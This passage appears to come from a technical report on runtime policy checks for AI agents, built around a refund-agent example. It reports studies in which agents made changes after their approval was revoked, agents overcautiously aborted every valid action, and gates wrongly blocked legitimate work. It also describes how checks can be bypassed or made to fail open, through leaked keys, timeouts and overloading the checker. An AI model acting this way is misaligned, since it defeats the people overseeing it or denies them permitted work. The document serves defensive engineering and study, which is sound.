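Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in the proof-checking language Lean and proved that it meets seven requirements. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context, however many steps the agent takes. The proofs cover the simplified actions but not Tether's method of inferring them. The researchers tested that method with generated commands and a hostile agent. The hostile agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as they repaired gaps, such as a failure to track a file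 with two names.

On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7 percent of 1,590 harmless runs. That scope excludes background processes and database queries, which Tether can block but not yet analyse. It also excludes attacks such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using benchmark runs, so false alarms could be more common on new tasks.

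Tether keeps state, but it cannot yet enforce the 1,000-euro rule because counts and rate limits are left to future work. Much of what a refund agent does would also fall outside Tether's current scope if the agent mostly queries databases and calls a payment service.

### How a new rule reaches an engine that is already running

A runtime engine can apply a new rule to the agent's next call without anyone editing the agent. But an old rule may still apply too. Suppose the retailer adds a Cedar rule that permits refunds of up to 200 euros and forgets to delete the one that permits up to 500. A refund of 350 euros still matches the old rule, so the engine allows it. The retailer has to change the old rule or add one that forbids refunds above 200 euros.

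A new rule may also be in a trial mode. AgentCore can log what a policy would have decided without enforcing the decision. For rules about individual web requests, OpenShell only logs violations by default, so the proxy still forwards requests that break a rule until an administrator turns on enforcement.

In AgentCore, changing a rule that depends on session history ends every session open under that engine because, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the recorded history no longer matches the current rules. The agent's next request fails, and its software must start a new session with an empty history. This prevents any session from continuing under the old rule, but the new history omits what the agent has already refunded. If the agent has refunded 900 euros by 15:00 and the retailer then lowers the daily limit from 1,000 to 800 euros, the count restarts at zero and the agent could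 refund another 800 euros, for a total of 1,700 that day. The retailer could avoid this by changing the limit at midnight or by keeping the total in the payment service.

According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell's network rules can change while a sandbox is running. To change the folders the agent may use, the user account it runs under or the settings for enforcing file restrictions in the operating system, an administrator must destroy the sandbox and create a new one. If the retailer decides on 1 June that the agent may no longer open a folder of fraud files, a sandbox created in March keeps its access until someone replaces it.

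Some network connections can also continue under old rules after the rules change. After a change, OpenShell closes ordinary web connections before it forwards another request, so the next request is subject to the new rule. It does not interrupt raw streams that are already open, such as a WebSocket, a two-way connection that a chat service might keep open for hours. If the retailer blocks that service at noon, the agent can keep using the open stream until it closes.

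The sandbox must also receive changes to its rules. According to OpenShell's policy documentation, sandboxes in production clusters can receive live updates, but those that read their policy from a file load it only once, at startup. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* states that a sandbox keeps its last working configuration when a refresh fails. This keeps the agent running during a network fault, but under the old rules.

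Reusing decisions can extend the delay. Suppose an engine fetches new rules every 30 seconds, and the gateway reuses each decision for up to five minutes. A decision made just before the engine fetches a new rule could remain in use for five and a half minutes after the retailer changes the rule. The retailer can shorten this delay by storing the policy's version with each decision and discarding decisions made under older versions. The gateway should not reuse decisions about the daily total, because every refund changes the amount that remains.

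Labels can go out of date in a similar way. Tether labels a copied file at the moment of copying. If the retailer classifies a document as sensitive in June, a copy that the agent made in May would still be public under the rules above. The retailer would have to find and relabel such copies itself.

### What each design assumes

| Design | What it checks | What it remembers between calls | What it relies on |
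|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The agent's next step | The history of the current task | Conditions that recognise the risky action |
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | Nothing | Accurate descriptions of the tools |
| ActGov | Facts about the call and its context | The history of the current task | Correct labels from a language model |
| Tether | The effects of a shell command | Labels on files and on what the agent has read | Complete tracing of the command |
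| AgentCore Policy | Tool calls through the gateway | Events in one session, for up to 24 hours | A session identifier that the agent cannot reset |
| OpenShell | Network connections and file access | Nothing | Requests whose address and type reveal their purpose |

AgentSpec's conditions can use the history of the current task, although Sistla and colleagues classify it as stateless, like Progent and OpenShell. A developer could therefore write a condition that adds up the refunds in a task, but it would miss refunds from other tasks.

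All six designs assume that the agent cannot act without going through the engine. Zhang and colleagues state this as a condition of ActGov's security, and AWS enforces policy only on tool traffic routed through its gateway. If a developer had left a payment key in the refund agent's code after testing, the agent could bypass the gateway and contact the payment service directly. OpenShell makes this harder by giving the agent a single network route, but its rules for ordinary web requests cover only the address and type of request, not an amount in the body, so it could block the payment service altogether but could not distinguish a refund of 200 euros from one of 350.

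Engines that check tool calls also rely on each tool doing what its description says. Suppose the refund tool adds the original shipping cost to whatever amount the agent enters. The agent requests 195 euros, the engine correctly allows it, and the customer receives 205. A second tool called "close return" might also pay the customer but have no "amount" input for the rule to test. Tether avoids part of this problem by monitoring what a command does on the agent's own machine, but it cannot monitor what the payment service does after receiving a request.

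## How much does checking every action help, and what does it cost?

Checking each action before it runs can help an agent complete more tasks correctly. In experiments, the gains were clearest where an agent often broke a rule that its tools did not enforce. But checks add delay and can block legitimate actions, keeping the rules accurate takes work, and approvals take people's time.

Much of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy, using tools that read and change a database. Three studies put a check, or gate, in front of the tools that change data:

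- Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.
- Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found no statistically significant effect on airline or retail tasks.
- *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports mixed results on airline tasks and gains for all eight models tested on telecom tasks.

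The gates themselves were quite different:

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im | *Think Before You Act* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | Four fixed rules | A language model | Fixed rules and a model that answers yes/no questions |
| What it reads | The proposed call and the current database | A shortened digest of the conversation | The call, the conversation and earlier tool results |
| After a refusal | The agent gets a reason and may try again | In the strictest setting, up to two new drafts, then the task ends | Up to two revisions, then the call goes through unchecked |

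### Whether the tools already enforce the rule

In the airline tasks, the cancellation tool cancels a booking even if the policy forbids it. It returns no error, so the agent may tell the customer that everything is in order. Reddy and colleagues found that 78 percent of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database incorrect without any error message. Their gates check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage charge is right, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it.

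Most of the gain came from the 26 of the 50 tasks in which a gate blocked something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The gate looks up the booking, so the false information doesn't affect its decision.

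The retail tools already refuse many forbidden calls. Im found that agents without gates made forbidden changes in only 0.8 percent of retail episodes, compared with 19.3 percent of airline episodes. A retail gate therefore had very few forbidden changes to prevent, but could still block valid requests. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to the retail tools, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 attempts, largely because a bug blocked corrected retries.

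The refund agent resembles the airline agent if the payment service accepts any amount. If the payment service already rejects refunds above 200 euros, checking the same limit again adds little.

Violations may be more common than language model judges report. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), such a judge found a violation in 9.7 percent of tau2-bench episodes without a guard, but these judges can miss many violations. In Im's study, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 episodes in which human reviewers had confirmed a forbidden change, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of them. When Im also gave Sol the policy, it caught all 11 but wrongly failed 40 of 55 fully correct episodes. A company that relies on such a judge to evaluate its agent may not notice the violations, or any benefit from preventing them.

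### What the gate can read

Im's gate used GPT-4.1 mini to judge each change from a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest was still too long, the gate cut it to eight messages. In one retail episode, a customer wanted to modify a pending order, but the digest left out the order's status because it appeared at character 950 of the database's reply. The gate rejected the valid change five times, and the episode ended with the order unmodified. In another episode, the digest left out the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

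Gates could still work despite this result. Im traced the defect in two episodes and did not rerun the experiment with a repaired gate, so nobody knows how much of the overall result the defect explains. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. In paired airline runs with GPT-4.1 mini, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without the gates and four only with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

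Fixed rules can be wrong too. When Reddy and colleagues audited their gates, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. They also tested a set of five gates, removing one at a time. Removing any gate except the cancellation gate raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points. They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the overall gain, yet removing it lowered the success rate by only 2 points, so the evidence for any single gate is weaker than the evidence for the set. They also tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they had written them for.

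*Think Before You Act* compares fixed rules with a model's judgment. Its gate, JevAct, uses code to check facts in the database records and a model called Kev to answer yes/no questions about the conversation. GPT-4.1 completed 50 percent of airline tasks without the gate, 57 percent with Kev alone, 68 percent with the code alone and 72 percent with both. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so the 4-point gain from adding Kev to the code amounts to two tasks.

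Neither kind of check catches every mistake. In a labelled sample of 101 incorrect calls, 42 failed none of JevAct's questions, because the questions are based on the company's policy, not on the customer's request. A 150-euro refund for the wrong order could pass for the same reason.

### What the agent does after a refusal

A gate might help simply by giving the agent a second attempt. JevAct tested this by sending every proposed change back once without examining it. GPT-4.1 did not improve with this placebo. But for gpt-oss-120b, the share of airline tasks completed in all three runs rose from 32 to 42 percent with both the placebo and the real gate. Reddy and colleagues did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the explanations their gates return.

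In the telecom tasks, the agent helps customers with faulty phone service, and its main failure is giving up too early. JevAct lists the remaining troubleshooting steps and sends the agent back to them. With this and the gate on changes, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.7 percent of tasks in all three runs, up from 39.5 percent. Much of that gain probably comes from reminding the agent to finish the job, so it is weak evidence about enforcing limits. There was no gain when gpt-oss-120b, rather than GPT-4.1, played the customer.

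Blocking a violation does not guarantee that the agent will find a permitted alternative. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts.

Stronger models may gain less because they break fewer rules. JevAct sent back 0.39 drafts per airline task from GPT-4.1 but only 0.08 from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 still improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with Reddy and colleagues' gates, though they ran that test only once. A company may also want a gate to stop rare violations, even if they hardly affect the success rate. JevAct would not suit that purpose because it could let a 350-euro refund through after two refusals.

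### When the check is right and the label is wrong

A check that applies its rule perfectly can still allow a violation if it receives incorrect information, as with VeriGuard and ActGov. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a prototype that controls which company documents reach an AI agent. Connectors fetch the documents and label each one with the roles that may read it. A permission engine compares these labels with the role of the agent's user.

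In the first evaluation, nobody had restricted the sales connector to the sales folder, so it fetched documents from the whole store and labelled them all as readable by sales staff. An agent working for a sales representative then made 47 queries, and 38 of them returned human resources or finance documents. Every permission check passed because the checks relied on those labels. Seven tests of the permission engine had found no fault because they supplied their own labels.

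With each connector restricted to its own folder, the leaks stopped. But the agent now received a relevant document for only 21 of the 35 queries it was entitled to have answered, or 28 after Mouzouni added client profiles to the sales sources. Some of the earlier success had depended on the missing restriction. The store held eight invented documents, so these rates don't predict results in a real company. But the error was easy to overlook, because versions of the paper from April 2026 presented results from the mislabelled setup as improvements.

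Checking more often would not have helped, because each check would have used the same wrong label. Mouzouni recommends taking labels from the system that owns the document and testing the whole route for leaks. The retailer could plant a harmless, marked note among its fraud files, ask the refund agent to email it to a test address, and see whether it arrives.

### Delay and upkeep

Fixed rules add almost no delay. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision. In *NEXUS* (2026), a small purpose-built monitor also took about 0.2 milliseconds, while GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds but was more accurate. Over 50 actions, GPT-4o would add about a minute, while the small monitor would add about a hundredth of a second plus any network delay.

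Calling a language model often can add more time and expense than the delay of a single check suggests. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard that calls a model to check risky operations during software tasks, about eight times per task. With the guard, average task time rose from 60 to 108 seconds and model costs rose by 38 percent. A rival system that called a model about 64 times per task increased task time by 356 percent, while AgentSpec's fixed rules added very little time.

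One way to reduce the delay is to use a language model only when fixed rules don't settle whether to allow an action. The system in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a model for 3.1 percent of its decisions, which cuts the average delay per task from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. The refund agent could likewise use a fixed rule to check amounts and a model to check the wording of emails.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to turn each version of a written policy into fixed rules, which cost $1.02 for the airline policy. The rules then ran without a model, while a language-model checker used for comparison made 347 calls. Task success did not differ significantly between the two.

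Generated rules still need testing. JevAct's code at first wrongly flagged 11.3 percent of correct changes, and a round of repairs based on logged calls reduced this to 1.4 percent. The retailer could test a new rule the same way, against last month's refunds.

Rules can also stop working when the platform changes. Under Microsoft's transition plan for Agent 365, its product for managing agents, existing rules set to "Block" would stop blocking on 1 July 2026. Administrators had to define them again in a new policy system, or their agents would keep running without those blocks.

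### Human approvals

Suppose the retailer sends refunds above 200 euros to a person instead of refusing them. If each agent handles 20 such refunds a day and each takes three minutes to review, one agent creates an hour of review work a day. Forty agents create forty hours a day, enough for five full-time reviewers.

A rule that uses too few facts adds to this work. Mouzouni's prototype can hold an agent's email until a person approves it through a channel the agent cannot access. But the request includes none of the email's text, so the rule holds every email, whether it contains confidential prices or only says that a coat has arrived.

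A guard can make each review quicker by giving the reviewer a reason and, where needed, a question to answer. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) does this in 1.57 seconds per step, on top of the agent's own 3.75. Llama Guard 3 takes 0.15 seconds but returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so the reviewer has to work out the problem alone.

Reviewers can also disagree about what a policy allows. Im asked two people to judge independently whether agents had followed the airline or retail policy in 120 episodes. They agreed on 65 percent at first, and on 74 percent after a meeting to clarify the criteria. A limit of 200 euros leaves less room for interpretation than those policies do, but "do not send confidential information" may leave just as much.

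### How wrongful blocks add up

A small error rate matters more when an agent takes many actions. If a check wrongly blocks a share *q* of legitimate actions, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a task of *n* actions runs without a wrongful block is

(1 − q)ⁿ

At 1 percent and 50 actions, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent.

| Legitimate actions wrongly blocked | Task of 5 actions | Task of 50 actions | Task of 200 actions |
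|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.5% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 1 percent | 95.1% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 5 percent | 77.4% | 7.7% | Less than 0.01% |

An agent can sometimes still complete its task after a wrongful block. If it finds another permitted way four times out of five, 0.2 percent of actions end in failure, and about 90 percent of 50-action tasks succeed.

Errors may also cluster. A rule that misreads orders with two delivery addresses might block all those orders and no others. Far more than 60 percent of tasks would then run smoothly, but the agent could never refund the affected customers, even if it retried.

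The retailer can reduce errors by checking only actions that change something. If five of the 50 actions do, the chance that a task isn't blocked rises from 60 to 95 percent. The retailer would still need to record which files the agent reads to enforce the rule against sending outside email after opening a fraud file.

When violations are rare, most of the actions a check blocks may be legitimate. Suppose one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the check catches every violation but also blocks 1 percent of legitimate actions. It will then block about ten legitimate actions for each violation. People who review the blocked actions may start approving them without much thought.

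*Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two guards that both stopped every attack in its tests. The agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the faster guard, which took 1.33 seconds per task, and 57 with a language-model judge, which took 4.80 seconds. The faster guard denied 25 proposed actions and the judge denied three, although some of those actions may have been mistakes by the agent.

### When the checker does not answer

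A checker can crash, lose its connection or take too long. In Copilot Studio, what happens then depends largely on a setting. An organisation can connect its agents to an external threat detection service, which may be its own software, another company's product or Microsoft Defender. When the service is Defender, the agent's orchestrator, which chooses the next step, contacts it before each tool call (Microsoft, 2026).

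The service receives the recent conversation, earlier tool results, and the proposed tool and its inputs. In an example from Microsoft's developer guide, an agent is about to email a customer with a hidden copy to an outside address, and the service blocks the call because of that address. The service can only allow or block the whole call. CrowdStrike, a security company whose product can fill this role, says in its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* documentation that a rule meant to alter the data only reports the problem and lets the call run.

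The service has one second to answer. If it doesn't, the agent goes ahead by default, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators as of February 2026. The average times for GPT-4o (1.2 seconds) and SAFETY SENTRY (1.57 seconds) both exceed that limit. A retailer that connected such a checker and kept the default could have most of its agent's calls run unchecked.

Administrators can choose "Block the query" instead. The documentation is inconsistent about whether this setting blocks the query after a timeout. The setting's description covers late answers as well as errors, and CrowdStrike also states that Copilot Studio applies the chosen behaviour after one second. But a note in the same administrators' guide and the guide for developers both state that the agent treats a late answer as permission, and neither mentions an exception. An administrator who needs blocking should test the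 setting with a service that deliberately answers late.

When the service blocks a call, the agent stops and tells the user that their message is blocked. A wrongful block ends the agent's work on that request, because the agent can't try another way. Copilot Studio also does not consult the service for older "classic" agents, which do not use a language model to choose their steps. If the refund agent is one of these, connecting a threat detection service has no effect on it.

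Other systems also fail open by default. If a call gets no answer, the policy engine in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) records that the call was unchecked and lets it run. Its documentation recommends blocking such calls where a rule is meant to be enforced, but an administrator has to select that setting. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes a coding agent whose optional policy check returns "allow" if the checking model fails or gives an unreadable reply. Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but they receive the "allow" instead.

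### Whether to fail open or closed

Failing open keeps the service running during a fault, and most of the actions it lets through are probably legitimate. Failing closed prevents violations during the fault but also stops all legitimate work that needs the check. The better choice depends largely on whether the organisation can undo a wrong action.

Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked action is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *D* the cost of delaying a legitimate action. Failing closed costs less when

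p × H > (1 − p) × D

Suppose one refund in fifty is wrong, each refund is worth 350 euros, and delaying a correct one costs the retailer 3 euros in complaints and staff time. If the retailer cannot recover a wrong payment, failing open costs an average of 7 euros per refund and failing closed costs 2.94. If it can usually recover the money, so that a mistake costs only 50 euros, failing open costs 1 euro per refund and becomes the cheaper choice.

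This calculation assumes that faults occur at random. If an attacker can overload the checker, or slow it down with a very long message, the actions that arrive during a fault are more likely to be harmful. Failing open would then let the attacker switch off the check just before a harmful action.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) argues for failing closed when an action could expose confidential data. Its guard screens the messages developers send to coding agents and blocks a message if the checking model takes longer than ten seconds. Nobody can take back leaked data, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

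Blocking every action can also be dangerous. The robot controller in *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects ordinary actions when its check fails, but still allows a few emergency actions that operators can authorise in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or asking a person for help. Each is allowed only under its own narrow conditions, so a fault does not give the robot general permission to act.

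The retailer could set a different response for each of the refund agent's actions:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | If the checker does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the status of the customer's own order | Little to undo | Allow and log |
| Save a draft email | Yes, by deleting it | Allow and log |
| Pay a refund | Sometimes, with effort | Hold until the checker recovers |
| Send an email outside the company | No | Block and ask a person |
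| Tell the customer that a person will reply | No, but a fixed message carries little risk | Allow, as an authorised emergency action |

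## Can an approved action lose its approval before it takes effect?

An approved action can lose its approval at any moment until it takes effect. A person may withdraw the approval, or a fact it was based on may change, after the runtime policy engine has already allowed the tool call. To catch this reliably, the service that carries out the action has to check the approval in the same step that applies the effect.

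Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for refunds above 200 euros, and one afternoon goes like this:

- At 14:00 a manager approves a refund of 350 euros for a returned coat.
- At 14:03 the agent reads the approval and calls the refund tool. The policy engine also finds the approval and allows the call, and the request joins the payment service's queue.
- At 14:10 a warehouse worker tells the manager that the customer's parcel was empty, and the manager withdraws the approval.
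- At 14:30 the payment service books the transfer.

The policy engine's decision was correct at 14:03. If the payment service checked that the order record had not changed since the agent read it, that check would also pass, because the withdrawal changed only the approval system.

An action taken after its approval is revoked can still look like a success. Santos-Grueiro ran three retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark gave every run full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

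### Approvals that failed in real products

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, each describing a flaw the vendor has since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered the action the product carried out, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, a person approved what the screen showed, but the product ran it with details the screen had left out.

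In the other five cases, the approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed, such as the contents of an approved file. In one of them, an organisation tightened its policy while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and the action still ran. This case resembles the refund that the agent requested on 31 May.

A later check alone would not have prevented the first 12 failures. If the approval record contains only "run this program", checking it again just before the program runs would still allow more than the person approved. The record also has to include exactly what the person approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so they show that both kinds of failure occur but not how common either is.

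Developers can easily create the same problem with general-purpose tools. In LangChain, the framework that AgentSpec also builds on, a developer can make an agent pause for approval before certain tool calls. The framework saves the agent's state, waits for a person's decision and then resumes, according to its *human in the loop* documentation. Santos-Grueiro found that the tested version did not reread the approval policy or any outside facts when it ran the approved call.

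*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) audits the approval features of agent frameworks. In eight frameworks, the researchers could test whether the action that runs is always the one the person approved. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In five frameworks, restoring an earlier saved state let the same approval take effect twice, which for the retailer could mean paying a customer twice.

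### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. At the commit point, the service must have at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect it is about to apply. For the 350-euro refund, a justification could have five parts:

- **Grant:** the manager's approval, which must still be live.
- **Premises:** the facts behind the approval, such as the current version of the order. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose supplier the company then blocks.
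- **Dependencies:** steps that must be finished first, such as the warehouse's inspection of the coat.
- **Binding:** a match between the approved refund and the one the service is about to pay, including the order, the amount and the account.
- **Path:** confirmation that nobody has cancelled the workflow that produced the request.

In slightly simplified notation, a justification J is valid when it passes eight tests:

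Valid(x, J) ⇔ Shape(J) and Trusted(J) and Coherent(J) and Live(g, c, σ) and Current(P, σ) and Ready(O, σ) and Bound(b, c) and Eligible(e, σ)

CTA(x, C) ⇔ for some J in C, Valid(x, J)

Here x is the situation at the commit point. It consists of σ, the true state of all the systems involved, and c, the exact effect, specified by an identifier, a target, an operation and a fingerprint of the contents. The letters g, P, O, b and e stand for the parts of J in the order listed above, and C is the set of all justifications offered for this effect.

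The last five tests examine those parts one by one. Shape checks that J contains every part the retailer's policy requires. Trusted checks that each claim comes from a party the policy accepts for it, so the warehouse can confirm an inspection but can't approve a refund. Coherent checks that every claim refers to the same justification. The policy must always require a grant and a binding, but it can leave out the other three parts where they don't matter.

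The second line needs only one valid justification. If two managers independently approve the same refund and one withdraws, the refund can still go ahead on the other's approval.

### Why two partly valid approvals are not enough

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the Coherent test with a support ticket. Approval 3, given when the ticket was at version 7, lets an agent change the ticket's status. Somebody then edits the ticket, making it version 8. A reviewer gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes that approval, but nobody revokes approval 3.

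| | Is the approval live? | Is it for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it is for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it is for version 8 |

A poorly designed checker might test the conditions separately. It would find a live approval, number 3, and a claim about the current version, issued with number 4. Because both claims are authentic, it would allow the change, even though no live approval covers the current version of the ticket.

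The rule requires a single justification that meets every condition. The checker has confirmed only that each condition is met by some justification, which may differ from one condition to the next. The Coherent test enforces the rule by rejecting a mixture of claims from approvals 3 and 4. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for leases, under which a system must justify each action with a single lease.

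Santos-Grueiro built a case like this in LangChain. The checker blocked the change, but let it through when Santos-Grueiro removed the seven-line coherence test. None of the 17 advisories describes such a combination, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice.

### How CommitGate applies the rule

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, sits in front of the service that applies the effect. A trusted adapter collects signed claims from the systems responsible for the facts, and CommitGate checks whether they include at least one complete justification. If they do, it forwards the request to the service, which must check again as it writes because the request could lose its approval between the two checks.

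Ensuring that an action is still approved when it takes effect is simplest when one service holds both the approvals and the records to be changed. That service can lock both, check the justification and make the change in a single step. A service that does all the checks itself is just as safe without CommitGate. CommitGate's main benefits are that it lets several services share the same checking code and reports which part of a justification is missing.

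Different services probably handle the retailer's approvals and payments. If so, the approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for this exact refund. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step that books the transfer.

A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is revoked. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was valid until time 12. The approval was revoked at time 11, but the payment service could still use the reservation until it expired. The method therefore limits how long a revoked approval can still be used to the lifetime of the reservation, plus any difference between the two services' clocks.

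Legitimate actions can fail if reservations expire too quickly. With the two services on separate cloud machines and 16 clients changing different records at once, 96.75 percent of changes finished when reservations lasted a tenth of a second, and all of them finished when reservations lasted one second. If the retailer's refunds wait in an overnight queue, the approval service should issue each reservation just before the booking. A reservation that lasted all night would let a refund go out hours after the manager had withdrawn the approval.

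CommitGate's first check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler checker applying the same policy to the same evidence. The complete process, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, so a retailer that currently has no late check would add more than a fraction of a millisecond. In one run on a desktop computer, issuing the reservation alone took about 30 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a refund.

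### Is it enough to tell the agent?

An agent that learns that an approval has been withdrawn could stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks, instructing them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the owner of one of the facts withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent then received no signal, received a notice with a tool's reply, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

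The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed its task by making an unauthorized change. The service in these runs did not check approvals.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
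| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's filter against cyber misuse refused the other runs.

The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it with its ordinary reading tools, but GPT still made the unauthorized change in eight of them and Gemma in 13.

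Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT a great deal and Sonnet somewhat, but made little difference for the others. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

Other evidence suggests that agents usually respect a refusal they know about. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out none of 300 denied actions and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. In one of the seven failures, GPT-6.1-Sol made one approved cancellation but asked again about another it already had permission to make.

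Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro showed each model the result of a validity check and asked it to commit or abort, with no chance to investigate. GPT committed only four of 215 invalid actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones.

Someone can withdraw an approval after the agent last checks it, however well the agent responds to notices. When Lilienthal and Hong combined three agent-side defences, the share of runs with a gap between check and use fell only from 12 to 8 percent.

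### What changed when the service checked

In another experiment, agents running on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, fixed bugs in a software library and published the result to production. In some runs, the owner revoked permission to publish after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish code after permission had been revoked, using a service that checked only whether the target was unchanged. The service published all 12. The protected service published none of the revoked versions, and it accepted all 12 versions from runs where permission was still valid. A quality check would not have stopped the revoked code, because it had passed its tests. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence.

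The LangChain experiment shows why a more careful model may not help. The agent requested a change, and LangChain paused for approval. The facts then changed, the reviewer approved the request, and LangChain carried it out. The model had no turn after the facts changed and before the request was carried out, so it could not reconsider. Across 23 runs, LangChain applied all 28 changes that no longer had valid approval. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, it refused all 28.

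An agent's own actions can also invalidate an approval. Each of the five models at least once sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, both approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. The protected setup refused the second change, although a reviewer who approves two changes together may well want both.

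Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the zeros for the protected services are weaker evidence than they look, because the services and the scoring applied the same rule. The experiments still show that the check works inside existing software and that agents often encounter it.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, compared ways of rechecking an action before it takes effect. A program independent of the checker changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after their first check, leaving 4,403 of them invalid. A system that relied on the first check let through all 4,403. Rechecking only the action itself let through 2,665, and rechecking only the surrounding state and authority let through 1,719. A full recheck let through none and still accepted all 5,899 valid actions.

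### What the method requires

The service must be able to check the approval and write the change in one indivisible step, which is difficult if another company runs the service. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tested a related design in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. Their design stops a payment request if someone withdraws the approval before the system submits the request, but a later withdrawal does not cancel it.

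The payment company also has to recognise when a request is a repeat and let the retailer look up the final result. Otherwise, if the reply gets lost, the retailer can't tell whether the customer has been paid, and trying again may pay the refund twice. All 210 of Tong and colleagues' main trials with Stripe produced the outcome they had specified in advance.

The parties that issue claims must be honest and careful. If the approval service reuses an identifier, or attaches the current version number to an old approval, a combination that nobody approved can pass the Coherent test. Every route to the effect must also go through the check, as with the policy engines.

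The rules must cover every fact that matters. Shu's system let through 25 percent of 2,560 attacks that other researchers had designed, because it did not represent some of the conditions the attacks violated. Shu's reimplementation of a checker like Santos-Grueiro's let through 44.5 percent. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and service, which supports the point that the result depends heavily on the rules.

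The refund limit is one such fact for the retailer. If the retailer's policy lists the limit in force as a premise, the refund requested on 31 May loses its approval on 1 June and stops at the commit point. Otherwise, the refund goes through.

Rules for cancelling approvals can also be too broad. In one LangChain test, an approval was tied to the whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read still led to refusals. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes cancelling only the affected part of an approval. If one of two travellers changes their date, the system keeps the other's approval. If the new fare is 120 dollars and the approved maximum was 100, the system asks only about the higher price.

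An approved payment can also exceed a shared budget if the requesting agent or another agent spends from it while a manager is deciding. Suppose the refund agent has paid out 600 of its 1,000 euros for the day and asks for approval of a 350-euro refund. Before the manager answers, the agent pays another customer 150 euros. The approved refund would now bring the total to 1,100 euros, which is 100 over the limit.

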